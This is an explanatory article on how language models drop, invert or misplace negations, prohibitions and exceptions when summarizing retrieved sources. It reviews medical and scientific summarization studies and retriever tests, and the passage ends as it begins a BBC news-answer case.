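# Negation and prohibition errors when language models summarize retrieved sources

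## What counts as a negation or prohibition error

A language model makes a negation or prohibition error when its summary drops, moves or reverses a "not", a ban or an exception in the source. For example, a guideline that forbids a drug for pregnant women might be summarized as recommending it for women in general. The error is often in a single word or clause, and the faulty sentence can read as smoothly as the correct one.

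Most people who use such a summary don't read the source, so they don't see the text that would expose the mistake.

### From a question to a summary

Many systems summarize documents that the user has never opened. They find the documents first, through a search step called retrieval, and then hand them to the language model. Engineers call the whole arrangement retrieval-augmented generation. It works roughly as follows:

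1. The system splits a collection of documents into passages and stores them.
2. When a user asks a question, the system compares it with the stored passages and ranks them by similarity. Older search methods match words. Newer ones, which Petcu, Bhargav and colleagues (2025), in *A Comprehensive Taxonomy of Negation for NLP and Neural Retrievers*, describe as dense retrieval, turn the question and the passages into lists of numbers and look for passages whose numbers lie close to the question's.
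3. The system places the top few passages in the model's input, along with the question and an instruction to answer from them.
4. The model writes the summary a word or part of a word at a time, with the passages and its own text so far as input.

In the last step, the model writes a new text instead of editing the passages down, so a "not" in the source appears in the summary only if the model writes it again.

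Retrieval can also drop a prohibition before the model starts summarizing. If the search returns a document's passage on dosage but misses its passage on warnings, the model may accurately summarize what it received, and the user still gets no warning. That summary is correct when compared with the retrieved passage but not with the whole document, so any count of errors depends on which text the evaluator used.

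### Faithful summaries, hallucinations and omissions

A summary is faithful when its source supports every statement in it, and unsupported content is a hallucination. Maynez, Narayan and colleagues (2020), in *On Faithfulness and Factuality in Abstractive Summarization*, divide hallucinations into intrinsic ones, which misrepresent material in the document, and extrinsic ones, which add material from outside it. The *Survey of Hallucination in Natural Language Generation* (2022) distinguishes the two by whether they contradict the source. Its example is an article reporting that the FDA, the US drug regulator, approved the first Ebola vaccine in 2019. If a summary states that the FDA rejected the vaccine, the hallucination is intrinsic because it contradicts the article. If a summary mentions Chinese trials of a COVID-19 vaccine, the hallucination is extrinsic because the article neither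 supports nor contradicts the claim.

An omission is relevant source content that is missing from the summary. The definition is limited to relevant content because every summary leaves something out. Medical researchers tend to judge relevance by its consequences. *Impact of Detailed Versus Generic Instructions on Fine-Tuned Language Models*, a study of computer-written instructions for patients leaving hospital, counts missing information as an omission only if it is clinically important and the patient needs it for safe and effective care. Under this definition, a missing ban on alcohol would be an omission, but a missing note on the colour of the tablets would not.

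### Kinds of negation

Polarity is whether a statement affirms or denies something, or whether a rule permits or forbids it. The word or word part that makes a statement negative is the negation cue. English has several sorts of cue, and only some of them look like negation:

- Separate words, such as "not", "no", "never" and "without".
- Word parts, as in "unsafe", "impossible" and "fearless".
- Words that negate by meaning, such as "avoid", "fail", "lack", "refuse" and "deny".

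Replacing a word with its opposite can reverse a statement without adding a negation. *GO FIGURE* (Gabriel, Celikyilmaz and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of a news summary in which Scotland's renewable energy output "increased" by 45%, which would report the opposite if "increased" became "decreased". The paper's "negation error" category is narrower and covers negated verbs that contradict the source, as when a summary states that the Irish prime minister "has not engaged" in diplomacy that the article describes. Swapped adjectives, such as "weak" painkillers for "powerful" ones, go into a separate category. A study with such categories can therefore report few negation errors even if many summaries reversed their sources.

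A summary can also drop a "not" without making an error. *It's not a Non-Issue* (Hossain, Anastasopoulos and colleagues, 2020), a study of machine translation, points out that a thief who "was not worried until the police arrived" can also be described as one who "only worried when the police arrived", which means the same thing without the "not".

The position of a cue matters as much as its presence. The scope of a negation, condition or exception is the part of the sentence it applies to. In "She did not go to the movies, but went to the theater instead", an example from Petcu and colleagues, the negation applies to going to the movies but not to going to the theater. Hossain and colleagues found a translation system that turned "The reason is not the Last Judgment" into "The last judgment is not the reason". Both versions contain the same "not", but the emphasis and the likely reading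 differ. Their examples come from systems entered in translation competitions in 2018 and 2019. The kinds of error carry over to summaries, but the error rates do not, because translators, unlike summarizers, are supposed to keep everything.

### Prohibitions, permissions and exceptions

A prohibition is a statement that an action must not be done. Prohibitions have a logic of their own, which philosophers study as deontic logic, the logic of duty and permission. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Deontic Logic* (2006) sets out the traditional scheme, in which one notion, obligation, defines the rest. Write O(p) for "it is obligatory that p". Then:

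- p is prohibited when its negation is obligatory: O(not p).
- p is permitted when its negation is not obligatory: not O(not p).
- p is omissible, meaning that one may leave it undone, when p is not obligatory: not O(p).

In this scheme, an act is prohibited exactly when it is not permitted. A summary that presents a forbidden act as permitted therefore reverses the rule, whether or not it contains a negative word. Moving a negation can also remove a prohibition. "You must not take this medicine" is O(not p), and "you need not take this medicine" is not O(p). Both contain one negation and one obligation, but the first places the negation inside the obligation, which forbids the medicine, while the second places it outside, which leaves the patient free to choose.

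An exception is a clause that removes some cases from a rule, often with "unless" or "except". Petcu and colleagues treat exceptions as set subtraction, distinct from ordinary negation. If S is everyone the rule covers and E is the group the exception removes, the rule holds for S minus E. An exception narrows the group a statement applies to, rather than reversing the statement as "not" does.

### One leaflet, six errors

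An invented medicine leaflet brings these pieces together:

> Adults may take two tablets a day, except those with liver disease, who must not take it. Do not drink alcohol.

The leaflet contains a permission, an exception that includes its own prohibition, and a second prohibition that applies to everyone. The table gives one faulty summary for each of six errors. Each summary is nearly as long as the leaflet so that it shows only one change.

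| Error | Faulty summary | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| Prohibition dropped | Adults may take two tablets a day, except those with liver disease, who must not take it. | The reader gets no warning about alcohol. |
| Prohibition inverted | Adults may take two tablets a day, except those with liver disease, who must not take it. You may drink alcohol. | The ban on alcohol has become a permission. |
| Exception dropped | Adults may take two tablets a day. Do not drink alcohol. | The permission now takes in people with liver disease. |
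| Scope shifted | Adults may take two tablets a day, except those with liver disease, who must not take it or drink alcohol. | The ban on alcohol seems to apply only to people with liver disease. |
| "Must not" weakened | Adults may take two tablets a day, except those with liver disease, who should avoid it. Do not drink alcohol. | A ban reads as advice. |
| Prohibition invented | Adults may take two tablets a day, except those with liver disease, who must not take it. Do not drink alcohol or drive. | The reader gives up driving for no reason found in the leaflet. |

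A checker might test only whether the leaflet entails each summary, meaning that the summary must be true if the leaflet is. The inverted prohibition fails this test, and so does the dropped exception if "adults" means all adults. The invented ban on driving also fails, because the leaflet doesn't mention driving. The other three summaries pass. The leaflet supports everything in the summary that omits the alcohol warning. The summary with the shifted scope is correct that people with liver disease must not drink, because nobody taking this medicine may. The advice to avoid the medicine also follows from the leaflet, because anyone who must not take a medicine should avoid it.

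Two of those three still mislead through what they imply. Readers will conclude that everyone else may drink if the ban on alcohol is attached to one group, and that there is room for judgment if the summary says "should avoid" where a stricter phrase was available. *The Deontic Gap* (Hart, Allred and colleagues, 2026) explains that "should" commonly expresses a recommendation, while "must" can mark a strong obligation and often has an official tone. The paper also counts such words in stories, answers and essays by people and by language models, and finds that the models used "should" and "have to" especially sparingly. That gives no reason to expect models to habitually replace "must not" with "should avoid", but the study did not cover summaries, where the model has a source's wording to preserve or lose.

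### Where an omission becomes a reversal

A reversal is an error in which the summary states or implies the opposite of the source. In the alcohol example, this is different from an omission. A summary that leaves out "Do not drink alcohol" does not mention alcohol. Some readers will take the silence as permission, but no sentence in the summary permits drinking.

Deleting the liver exception is also an omission, because the model only removes words, but the result is a reversal because the remaining words change meaning. In the leaflet, "Adults may take two tablets a day" excluded adults with liver disease. Without the exception, it covers all adults and so permits people with liver disease to take a medicine that the leaflet forbids them.

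A missing exception is much harder to excuse in dosage instructions than in a newspaper article, because patients apply the instructions to their own case and can't guess which exception is missing. For a newspaper article, one could argue with some force that a summary saying "adults may take two tablets" is incomplete but not wrong, since nobody expects a loose generalization like "birds fly" to hold without exceptions.

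A summary that drops an exception allows too much if the rule is a permission and forbids too much if the rule is a prohibition, as when "no visitors except parents" becomes "no visitors".

The same effect turns up well outside medicine. The test data in *InFi-Check* (Bai, Si and colleagues, 2026), built for programs that check text against a source, include an error made purely by shortening a phrase. "Net revenue attributable to the parent company" becomes "net revenue", which is a different figure. Hossain and colleagues report a translation error in which the Turkish original tells people not to run for office if they cannot take criticism from voters. The system left out the "don't" and produced a sentence in which people who cannot take criticism are candidates. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) observe in *Lost in Context Compaction* that a deletion from users' standing instructions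 to AI systems likewise leaves the task unchanged but alters which actions are acceptable.

A summary can also misrepresent its source while copying it word for word. *Extractive is not Faithful* (Zhang, Wan and Bansal, 2022) examined summaries made up entirely of sentences or parts of sentences from news articles. One article reported that more than 200 climbers had died trying to reach the top of Mount Everest and, separately, that an expedition would clear rubbish from the mountain. A summary joined two extracts so that the climbers seemed to have died "to clean up the trash". Other summaries passed a strict entailment test but still misled because they included a sentence without the neighbouring one that explained it.

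Researchers have not settled on one way to classify such cases. *Large language models in healthcare*, a review of medical uses, lists clinically consequential omission as a type of hallucination and gives a missing contraindication (a condition that rules out a treatment) as its example. Under the definitions above, a missing contraindication is a hallucination only if the remaining text asserts something that the source does not support. Two teams could agree on what the same hundred summaries contained and still report different numbers of omissions and reversals. It is safer to classify by result and count a summary as a reversal if it permits what the source forbids, even if the model only left something out. The choice of classification affects any claim that reversals do more harm than omissions, because dropped exceptions can be counted as either.

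### Unfaithful and untrue

All of these definitions compare a summary with its source, not with the facts. If the leaflet is out of date and later research has shown the medicine to be safe for people with liver disease, a summary that keeps the exception is faithful to the leaflet but false. A summary that drops the exception is true, but it reverses what the leaflet says. This is still a summarization error, because the model reached the truth by omitting a clause that it would have omitted just as easily from a correct leaflet.

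Additions raise the same problem in a milder form. Maynez and colleagues describe a summary that dated a London mayoral election to 2016, which was correct but appeared nowhere in the article. They accept such additions if the added information is accurate and improves the summary, though they found that over 90% of the extrinsic hallucinations in their sample were wrong. *LLM-Generated Lay-Language Protocols for Molecular Tumor Board Patients*, a study of plain-language documents for cancer patients, goes further and argues that patients need explanations absent from the source in order to understand it. A summary of the leaflet might reasonably add that alcohol strains the liver.

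An added prohibition is harder to excuse than an added explanation. "Do not drive" may be sensible advice for someone on a new medicine, but in a summary of this leaflet it appears to be the manufacturer's instruction, which the manufacturer never gave.

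## Error counts in medical and scientific summaries

Most evaluations of summaries report total errors without counting negation errors separately. The most detailed separate count is in *A framework to assess clinical safety and hallucination rates of LLMs* by Asgari, Montaña-Brown and colleagues (2025), for which doctors checked 450 medical consultation notes sentence by sentence.

### One negation error for every eight notes

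The team ran 18 experiments with 25 consultations each. In nearly all of them, GPT-4 turned a transcript of a doctor-patient conversation into a clinical note. Most of the transcripts came from a public set of mock primary care consultations. Two doctors compared each note with its transcript, marking hallucinated sentences in the note and clinically relevant sentences in the transcript that the note left out. They rated an error as major if it could change the patient's diagnosis or treatment when left uncorrected, and as minor otherwise.

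A senior clinician settled disagreements. Of the 12,999 sentences in the notes, 191 (1.47%) were hallucinations, of four types:

| Type | What the note does | Sentences | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fabrication | Adds information that is not in the transcript | 82 | 43% |
| Negation | Negates a clinically relevant fact | 56 | 29% |
| Contextual | Mixes up unrelated topics | 33 | 17% |
| Causality | Gives a cause that the transcript does not support | 20 | 10% |

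Negation errors made up about 0.4% of all note sentences, or one for every eight notes. At that rate, a doctor who sees 24 patients in a day would have about three such errors in that day's notes.

Negation errors appeared mostly in the plan, the part of a note that records treatment, tests and follow-up, and contradicted what the doctor and patient had said. Colleagues who were not at the consultation act on the plan. Asgari et al. considered negation the most concerning type of hallucination.

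The doctors rated 84 of the 191 hallucinations as major (44%), compared with 286 of the 1,712 omissions (16.7%). The 44% covers all four types of hallucination, so it is not a severity rate for negation errors alone. A hallucination was more likely to be major than an omission, but there were more than three times as many major omissions, so the ratings alone do not show which kind of error does more harm.

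The count of 56 negation errors also excludes negatives that the notes left out entirely. If a patient reports having no fever and the note does not mention fever, the study counts the error as an omission. It sorts omissions by topic, such as current problems or medical history, and not by whether the missing statement was negative. The 1,712 omissions therefore include an unknown number of lost negatives and warnings.

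The overall rate of one negation error per eight notes is an average over very different set-ups, so it does not describe any particular product. One experiment, in which the model extracted a list of facts before writing, produced 54 of the 191 hallucinations. Another started from a deliberately bad note to test whether the model could repair it in a second pass. In a third, clinicians wrote the notes, which had slightly more hallucinations than the model's but fewer omissions.

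### What happened when the prompt changed

Three of the experiments show how much the results depended on the instructions. Each row covers 25 notes.

| Set-up | Major hallucinations | Major omissions | Minor omissions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Structured prompt | 4 | 24 | 114 |
| Revised prompt | 1 | 10 | 74 |
| Facts extracted first | 25 | 47 | 188 |

The revised prompt included the instruction "Include ALL important negations in the relevant sections", with the example that the patient has no fever. It also had a new template for the note, an "unknown" option for the status of a medical problem, and rules on recording drug allergies and preserving quantities. It no longer included a warning that every decision was a matter of life or death. Nobody tested the negation instruction separately, so its effect is unknown.

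The drop in major hallucinations could easily be luck. If five errors fell at random between two equal sets of notes, they would split four to one or five to zero more than a third of the time. The drop in major omissions from 24 to 10 is harder to attribute to luck.

A second series of experiments, in which the model had to return its notes in a fixed data format for electronic health records, gave similar results. The first version of the prompt had no line about negations, and the later ones did, along with other new style rules. Major omissions fell from 61 to 0 and minor ones from 130 to 54, but hallucinations fell only from 4 to 3. This is roughly what one would expect from the wording, because asking the model to include negations addresses missing negatives but does little to stop it from reversing them.

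Extracting facts first made everything worse. Besides the increases in the table, minor hallucinations rose from 5 to 29. A possible reason is that the model wrote the note from the list it had extracted from the conversation, so any mistake in the list carried over. The study does not give the number of negation errors in this experiment, but negations can get lost at such a step. *NSIDDx* (2026), which describes a system for suggesting diagnoses, reports 26 cases in which the system matched a symptom that the patient had denied to a standard medical term for having it. For example, denied "hemoptysis" (coughing up blood) became "hemoptysis". That system does not write summaries, but it also converts free text into a list before using it.

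The Asgari study is a limited guide to summaries of retrieved documents. It tested one model, a version from June 2023. The model received whole transcripts, so no search step could miss a passage. Consultations also differ from written guidance because they contain many denied symptoms but few, if any, lists of rules with exceptions. All the authors worked for Tortus AI, and the first prompts came from the company's product. Volunteer doctors did the initial labelling, and the company's senior clinicians made the final decisions.

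### Summaries of written notes

Evidence on written sources comes from Williams, Bains and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating large language models for drafting emergency department encounter summaries*. They gave GPT-4, in the same June 2023 version, 100 notes by emergency doctors at a San Francisco hospital. It shortened them from a median of about 800 words to 235. Two emergency medicine residents reviewed each summary for three kinds of error:

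- 10% of the summaries had an inaccuracy, mainly something that the note contradicts.
- 42% had a hallucination, which in this study means content whose correct version is not in the note at all.
- 47% left out clinically relevant information.

Four of the ten inaccuracies reversed a fact, judging by the reviewers' descriptions. One summary reported a negative examination as positive. Another described an abnormal pelvic CT scan as normal. A third recorded a painkiller as given when the doctor had ordered it but the patient never received it. The fourth described a patient who had never smoked as a former smoker. This is one reversal per 25 summaries, although four cases are too few for a reliable rate.

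None of the four was a reversed prohibition, but the reviewers found an invented one, an instruction to avoid morphine that was not in the doctor's note.

When the older GPT-3.5-turbo summarized the same notes, 36% of its summaries had an inaccuracy. Contradictions were therefore much rarer with the newer model, but omissions were about as common (50% and 47% of summaries). If later models continue this pattern, reversals will decline faster than omissions, but two models from one company are weak evidence of a trend.

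One emergency physician also rated the potential harm of each GPT-4 error on a scale from 0 to 7. Inaccuracies averaged 0.70, omissions 0.67 and hallucinations 0.42. Inaccuracies, which contradict the note, scored almost the same as omissions, whereas the gap between hallucinations and omissions was large in the consultation notes. The reviewers' checklist for the physical examination covered positive findings, so the omission count probably misses many negative findings that the summaries left out.

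### Newer models

Studies from 2026 test newer models, but they do not isolate negation. Paschali, Aali and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Evaluation of Large Language Models for Patient-Friendly Radiology Report Summarization*, come closest. They checked whether a summary changes when its source does:

1. A program replaced terms in radiology reports with others that changed the meaning, using a dictionary of 247 terms that a radiologist had approved.
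2. Six language models wrote plain-language summaries of the original and altered versions of 300 reports.
3. Another model, GPT-5, compared the two summaries and listed the differences.
4. If an altered term was not on that list, the researchers counted a miss.

Some of the replacements changed how certain a finding was. For example, "no evidence" of an inflamed gallbladder became "cannot exclude" it, which turned a denial into a possibility. GPT-5-mini missed 22.3% of the 382 changes in certainty, and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 missed 19.6%. They missed fewer of the changes to disease names and other pathology terms, 8.1% and 11.7% respectively.

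These percentages are not comparable with the 0.4% from the consultation notes, because they are shares of deliberately planted changes, not of ordinary sentences. They may also be too high as a measure of the summaries, because a miss could mean either that the summary ignored the change or that GPT-5 failed to list it. The program made up to 16 replacements in one report, which can make the text contradict itself. The category covers expressions of certainty in general, so the rate for "no evidence" alone could be higher or lower.

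The researchers also hand-sorted 100 hallucinations from GPT-5-mini's summaries. The largest group, with 45, was recommendations for follow-up that the report did not contain. Invented follow-up was also common in the emergency department summaries. Models seem prone to adding advice to medical texts, which can mislead readers as much as leaving out an instruction.

*Vision-Enabled AI scribes reduce omissions in clinical conversations* describes a smaller test of software that records a patient's medicines from video and sound. In simulated interviews, the software got 46 of 2,160 data points wrong. Most of the errors were in details such as dates of birth, drug names and strengths, but in one case the software reversed the meaning by recording an allergy to prawns as no known allergies.

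*Faithful by Design* by Robert Williams (2026) presents a benchmark of 1,800 clinical trial summaries written by GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 2.5 Flash for doctors, patients and the organizations that pay for treatment. One person scored 51 of them on six dimensions, from 1 for a clear violation to 3 for full faithfulness. The lowest average score was 1.55, for unsupported claims, followed by 2.29 for factual accuracy. No dimension covers negation. A reversed result would presumably lower the accuracy score, which would not distinguish it from a wrong percentage. The benchmark was also unlikely to reveal when summaries left out exclusions, because the models did not receive the trials' eligibility criteria, which list who could not take part.

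The benchmark's second round added a retrieval step, in which the models received ten related research abstracts as background, along with the trial record they had to summarize. A separate program estimated how likely each summary sentence was to contradict the record. On a scale from 0 to 1, the average estimate fell by 0.010 for GPT-4o and hardly changed for the other two models. An effect this small would make little difference to a reader. Because the abstracts served only as background, this round also did not test how well the models summarize retrieved text itself.

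### Why the rates are hard to compare

Published hallucination rates for medical summaries run from 1.47% to 61.6%, according to *MEDAI-LLM-SUMM* (Khoruzhaya, Varyukhina and colleagues, 2026), a checklist for reporting such studies. The lowest rate comes from the consultation notes, and it is low partly because it is a share of sentences. The same 191 hallucinations come to 42 per 100 notes. The match with the 42% of emergency department summaries that contained a hallucination means little, because that study did not count contradictions as hallucinations, and almost a third of its hallucinations arose because the model filled in words that the hospital had blacked out for privacy.

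Doctors also disagree about what counts as an error. In *CARE* (2026), clinicians labelled sentences in medical summaries from several datasets, and each rater found between 2 and 32 hallucinated sentences per dataset. Agreement between pairs of clinicians, measured by F1, ranged from 0.44 to 0.80. F1 is twice the number of sentences both raters marked, divided by the total number of marks they made, so a score of 1 means perfect agreement. Because the raters found so few errors, a few disputed sentences can change an error rate considerably, and only a fraction of those sentences involve negation errors.

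Few researchers analyse the types of error that models make. Of the 30 studies that Bednarczyk, Reichenpfader and colleagues reviewed in *Scientific Evidence for Clinical Text Summarization Using Large Language Models*, six analysed how the models failed and one analysed risks to patients. Reviewers who look for reversals may not count them separately. The instructions for reviewing AI-written clinical notes in *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (2026) list stating that a patient has a symptom they denied as an error to flag, but put it in the same class as a wrong dose or a fact about the wrong relative.

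Reports from doctors who use such software are no more specific. In *Ambient AI in primary care*, a survey of British general practitioners, 44% of the 141 users reported finding errors in 10% to 30% of the documentation. About half of the users considered the errors minor or insignificant.

### Lost limits in science summaries

Summaries of research often lose the limits of a finding, such as whom the researchers studied and for how long. This differs from losing a "not", but the result can resemble a dropped exception. Peters and Chin-Yee (2025), in *Generalization bias in large language model summarization of scientific research*, measured this in 4,900 summaries by ten language models. The sources were 200 abstracts from science and medical journals and 100 full medical articles. They looked for three signs of a broad conclusion:

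- A general statement about a whole category, such as "parental warmth is protective", with no indication of how many people it holds for.
- A result in the present tense, which suggests that it holds beyond the people in the study.
- A recommendation to act.

Of the 100 medical abstracts, 20 contained a broad conclusion. After a plain request for a summary, LLaMA 3.3 70B included a broad conclusion in 89 summaries, ChatGPT-4o in 65, DeepSeek in 46, Claude 3.5 Sonnet in 31 and the older Claude 2 in 19.

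In one case, the original paper concluded that the diabetes drug dulaglutide, at two specific weekly doses, controlled blood sugar better than a placebo over 26 weeks in young people, with no effect on body mass index. LLaMA 3.3 70B called the drug "an effective and safe treatment option" for young people with type 2 diabetes, omitting the doses, the duration and the lack of effect on body mass index.

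A summary can also preserve a negation but overgeneralize the claim. One abstract reported that drinking caffeinated coffee "did not result in significantly more" premature heartbeats than avoiding caffeine. ChatGPT-3.5 wrote that coffee "does not significantly increase" them. This turns a finding about the trial's participants into one about coffee drinkers in general, but it is not a negation error because the claim is still correctly negated.

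It would be misleading to treat the study's error rates as rates of serious distortion, because a change from past to present tense is enough to count as an error, and many readers would barely notice it. Peters and Chin-Yee accept that broad statements can be justified and useful. They measured whether the summary was broader than its source, not whether the broader claim was true.

The results on recommendations are more relevant to lost rules. Four older models wrote a total of 800 summaries in response to the plain request. Of these, 19 added a recommendation that was not in the abstract, and 30 omitted one that was.

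When the prompt included the words "do not introduce any inaccuracies", the odds of a broad conclusion were 1.9 times as high as with the plain request. DeepSeek's count for the medical abstracts rose from 46 to 87, though Claude 3.5 Sonnet's fell from 31 to 24. For consultation notes, the prompts associated with fewer omissions named the content to keep, including negations. The tasks and models differ too much for a firm conclusion, but together the results support specific instructions more than general appeals for accuracy.

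Human experts did better than the models. Peters and Chin-Yee compared three OpenAI and DeepSeek systems' summaries of the 100 full articles with summaries that specialists had written for *NEJM Journal Watch*, a digest for doctors. The odds of a broad conclusion were 4.85 times as high for the models. Odds are the chance that something happens divided by the chance that it doesn't, so if 30% of the human summaries had a broad conclusion, about 68% of the models' summaries would have one. The specialists were writing for other experts, and university press officers might have drawn broad conclusions more often.

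### Contrary evidence from dialogue summaries

Not every study has found negation to be a problem. In *A Bag of Tricks for Dialogue Summarization*, Khalifa, Ballesteros and McKeown (2021) used BART, a language model much smaller than GPT-4, and a dataset of about 16,000 everyday chats with human-written summaries. Earlier researchers had suggested that negation makes such chats hard to summarize, so the team trained a second model to find the scope of each negation and mark where it starts and ends. In "I don't know what to do", the markers enclosed "know what to do". They then trained BART on the marked chats.

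The markers did not improve the summaries' ROUGE scores, which measure how many words and word sequences a summary shares with one written by a person. On the test chats, the score for two-word sequences went from 25.20 without markers to 24.96 with them, and the other scores changed just as little. The researchers then reread the chats that the earlier work had identified as difficult because of negation. They found that BART had handled the negations well in all of them and concluded that the markers had only added noise.

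The rereading is better evidence than the ROUGE scores, because ROUGE gives a missing "not" no more weight than any other missing word. If the human summary is "Tom will not come to the party because he is ill", a summary without the "not" still contains ten of its eleven words, so an improvement in negation could go unnoticed. However, the rereading covered a selection of examples, and the paper gives no error rate. Friends chatting about their plans also rarely state rules with exceptions.

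A year earlier, Joshi, Katariya and colleagues (2020), in *Dr. Summarize*, had found clear reversals in summaries of short exchanges from online medical consultations. In one exchange, the doctor asked whether the patient had taken any medication and the patient answered "no", but the basic model wrote "took medication for it". In another, the patient said yes to chest pain while coughing, but the summary read "no chest pain while coughing".

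Their basic model chose each word of the summary in one of two ways, by generating it from a fixed vocabulary or by copying it from the conversation. The team added a third option, a marker meaning that the statement is negated. The probability of the next word w became:

P(w) = p_gen × P_vocab(w) + p_copy × P_source(w) + p_neg × P_marker(w)

The three weights p_gen, p_copy and p_neg add up to 1, and the model recalculates them for every word. Because negation has its own weight, the marker does not compete with thousands of ordinary words. A further version was also trained to attend to words such as "no", "nope" and "not" in the conversation.

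A program then checked whether each summary correctly affirmed or negated its medical terms. The score, again an F1, combined precision (the share of the summary's negations that were correct) and recall (the share of the correct negations that the summary contained). The basic model scored 70.1 out of 100, the model with the marker scored 76.9, and the model with both changes scored 81.5.

Differences in the models and the texts could explain why one team found a problem and the other did not. BART was pretrained on a large body of general text before it was given any chats. The medical model was older and smaller, and was pretrained on news articles and then trained on only 1,365 medical exchanges. In a medical interview, the symptom is also usually in the doctor's question and the negation in the patient's answer, so a model that copies the question and omits the answer reverses the meaning.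 Most retrieved documents state both in one sentence, which should be easier, but question-and-answer pages and completed forms separate them too.

The doctors who judged the medical summaries did not notice the improvement in negation. Two of them compared pairs of summaries for 167 exchanges. They preferred a version with both negation changes in 26.9% of cases and the basic model in 25.7%, and rated the two equally good or equally bad in the rest. Another version copied more from the conversation and had no special treatment of negation. The doctors clearly preferred it to the basic model, by 37.1% to 18.5%, although its negation score of 67.3 was slightly lower. Joshi and colleagues found that the summaries became less coherent when they added the negation features. Doctors comparing two summaries may favor readable sentences and complete facts, and can miss a reversed answer in a summary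 that has both.

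## Reversed advice in search and news answers

In 2021, Google answered a search about what to do after a seizure with a list of things a hospital had told people not to do, including holding the person down and putting something in their mouth. The hospital's web page had a "do not" heading above the list. Google showed the list at the top of its results without the heading, so the warnings read as instructions.

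The seizure advice appeared before Google introduced AI Overviews, the summaries that its Gemini model now writes at the top of many results pages. It was in a featured snippet, which Google describes as "a little piece of a website". The snippet repeated the hospital's own words, and the error came from where the extract began.

### How splitting a page separates a ban from its list

Systems that retrieve passages for a language model can make the same error, because they also cut pages up. Developers commonly split a page every few hundred words, or at paragraph breaks and headings. Suppose a first-aid page contains this list:

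> During a seizure, do not:
> - hold the person down
> - put anything in their mouth
> - give them food or drink

If the split falls after the first line, the next passage starts with "hold the person down" and contains no negation. It still matches a question about what to do during a seizure well, because it lists actions people take during seizures. A model that summarizes this passage accurately will recommend all three forbidden actions.

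Developers can reduce the problem in several ways:

- Copying each heading into every passage below it would keep "do not" attached to the list.
- Letting neighbouring passages overlap helps with the first few items, but the end of a long list can still lose its heading.
- Giving the model the whole section once a passage matches is safer, though it takes up more of the model's input.

None of these helps if the warning is in a section the search did not return, which can happen when a leaflet puts dosage and warnings under separate headings.

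Outsiders can't easily tell how often bad splits cause reversed advice in commercial products, because they can see which pages an answer cites but usually not which passages the model received.

### Why a statement and its negation get similar scores

A search can also return a passage with the wrong polarity. Dense retrievers commonly score a passage by the cosine of the angle between its list of numbers, or vector, d and the question's vector q:

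cos(q, d) = (q · d) / (|q| × |d|)

The top line multiplies the two lists number by number and adds up the results. The bottom line divides by the lengths of the two vectors, so only their directions matter. A score of 1 means both point the same way.

In a simplified example with three numbers per text, the first two could represent the topic and the third the polarity:

| Text | Vector |
|---|---|
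| Does vaping help smokers quit? | (0.9, 0.4, 0) |
| Vaping helps smokers quit. | (0.9, 0.4, 0.1) |
| Vaping does not help smokers quit. | (0.9, 0.4, −0.1) |

The two statements contradict each other, but their cosine similarity is 0.98. The question scores 0.995 with both, so the retriever can't rank one above the other. Negating the question would not help much. If its third number were −0.1, it would score 1 with the negative statement and 0.98 with the positive one, and a small difference in wording elsewhere in the passages could outweigh that gap. Real vectors have no single number for polarity, but the same problem arises whenever the topic contributes much more to the score than the "not" does.

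The usual training method probably explains part of this. Developers train a retriever to place a question's vector near the matching passage's vector and far from those of other passages. Most of the other passages are about different subjects, so the retriever can pick out the match by topic alone. Petcu and colleagues point out that training that separates texts by content is poorly suited to negation, because a statement and its negation have similar content but convey opposite information.

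### Testing retrievers on negation

Researchers measure the problem with paired tests, such as the well-known NevIR (2024). Each item has two questions that differ only in a negation, and two documents that differ in the same way. One question might ask which painkillers are safe in pregnancy and the other which are not. The retriever passes only if it ranks the right document higher for both questions.

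Random guessing passes 25% of the items, because each item has two questions, guessing has a 50% chance on each, and both answers must be right. A retriever that ignores negation passes none, because it ranks the same document first for both questions and so gets one of them wrong.

Developers can train a retriever on such items, but Petcu and colleagues note that training on NevIR noticeably reduced performance on MS MARCO, a standard collection for testing ordinary search.

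Abrishamchian, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Coverage Under Contradiction*, built a larger test that shows how current retrievers respond when a document changes sides:

1. They took factual claims from six existing datasets, along with the documents that support them.
2. A language model, Llama 3.3 70B, wrote a negated version of each claim.
3. The same model rewrote the supporting part of each document so that it backed the negated claim, and left the rest alone. This produced 63,372 pairs of original and edited documents.
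4. Three retrievers scored both documents in a pair for a query about their topic.

In one pair, the original document stated that a child's white blood cell count "will return to normal" after an infection, while the edited version stated that it "often remains elevated". Many of the edits, like this one, reversed a claim without adding a "not".

The table shows the share of pairs in which each retriever scored the original document higher. BM25 is an older method that matches words, while Qwen3 and Jina are dense retrievers. A retriever that could not distinguish the two documents would score about 50%.

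| Size of the edit | BM25 | Qwen3 | Jina |
|---|---|---|---|
| Under 2% of the document | 83.9% | 58.1% | 56.3% |
| Over 25% of the document | 61.4% | 60.5% | 55.2% |
| All pairs | 68.8% | 56.0% | 52.2% |

The smallest edits are the clearest test because they change little besides the claim. On these edits, the two dense retrievers performed close to chance, and their scores for the two documents typically differed by 0.01 or less.

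BM25's much better result of 84% does not show that word matching can recognize a negation. BM25 adds up points for each query word based on how often the document contains it and how rare the word is, then adjusts for the document's length. An edit can change the score only by changing those counts or the length. The most likely explanation for BM25's preference is that the rewriting removed some of the query words.

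The queries in this test named a topic without taking a side, so both documents were relevant. A good search might return both, and preferring the original was not the correct answer. The results matter most to readers when a collection contains conflicting pages, such as current guidance and an outdated version that gives the opposite advice. A dense retriever may then rank the outdated page first about as often as the current one. A model that receives only the outdated page can summarize it faithfully and still give the wrong advice.

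Abrishamchian and colleagues also counted how many of a topic's claims the top 20 results covered. After they added the edited documents and negated claims, coverage fell by 21% of its starting value for BM25, 23% for Qwen3 and 24% for Jina, so BM25 had almost no advantage on this measure. Some decline was inevitable because the same number of results had to cover more claims.

The quality of the edits adds some uncertainty. Two people checked 120 pairs, and one judged the negated claim to be a genuine contradiction in 90% of them, the other in 78%. They disagreed more about whether the edited document no longer supported the original claim, which one found in 88% of cases and the other in 58%. Similar scores were reasonable where an edited document still supported the original claim, so the dense retrievers may separate clean reversals somewhat better than the table suggests.

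### Gemini's answer on vaping

The best-known case of reversed advice in a news answer comes from a BBC study published in February 2025. According to Owen (2025) in Harvard's Nieman Lab, the BBC gave ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity access to its website, then asked them questions about the news and prompted them to use BBC articles as sources where possible. BBC journalists who knew the topics reviewed the answers.

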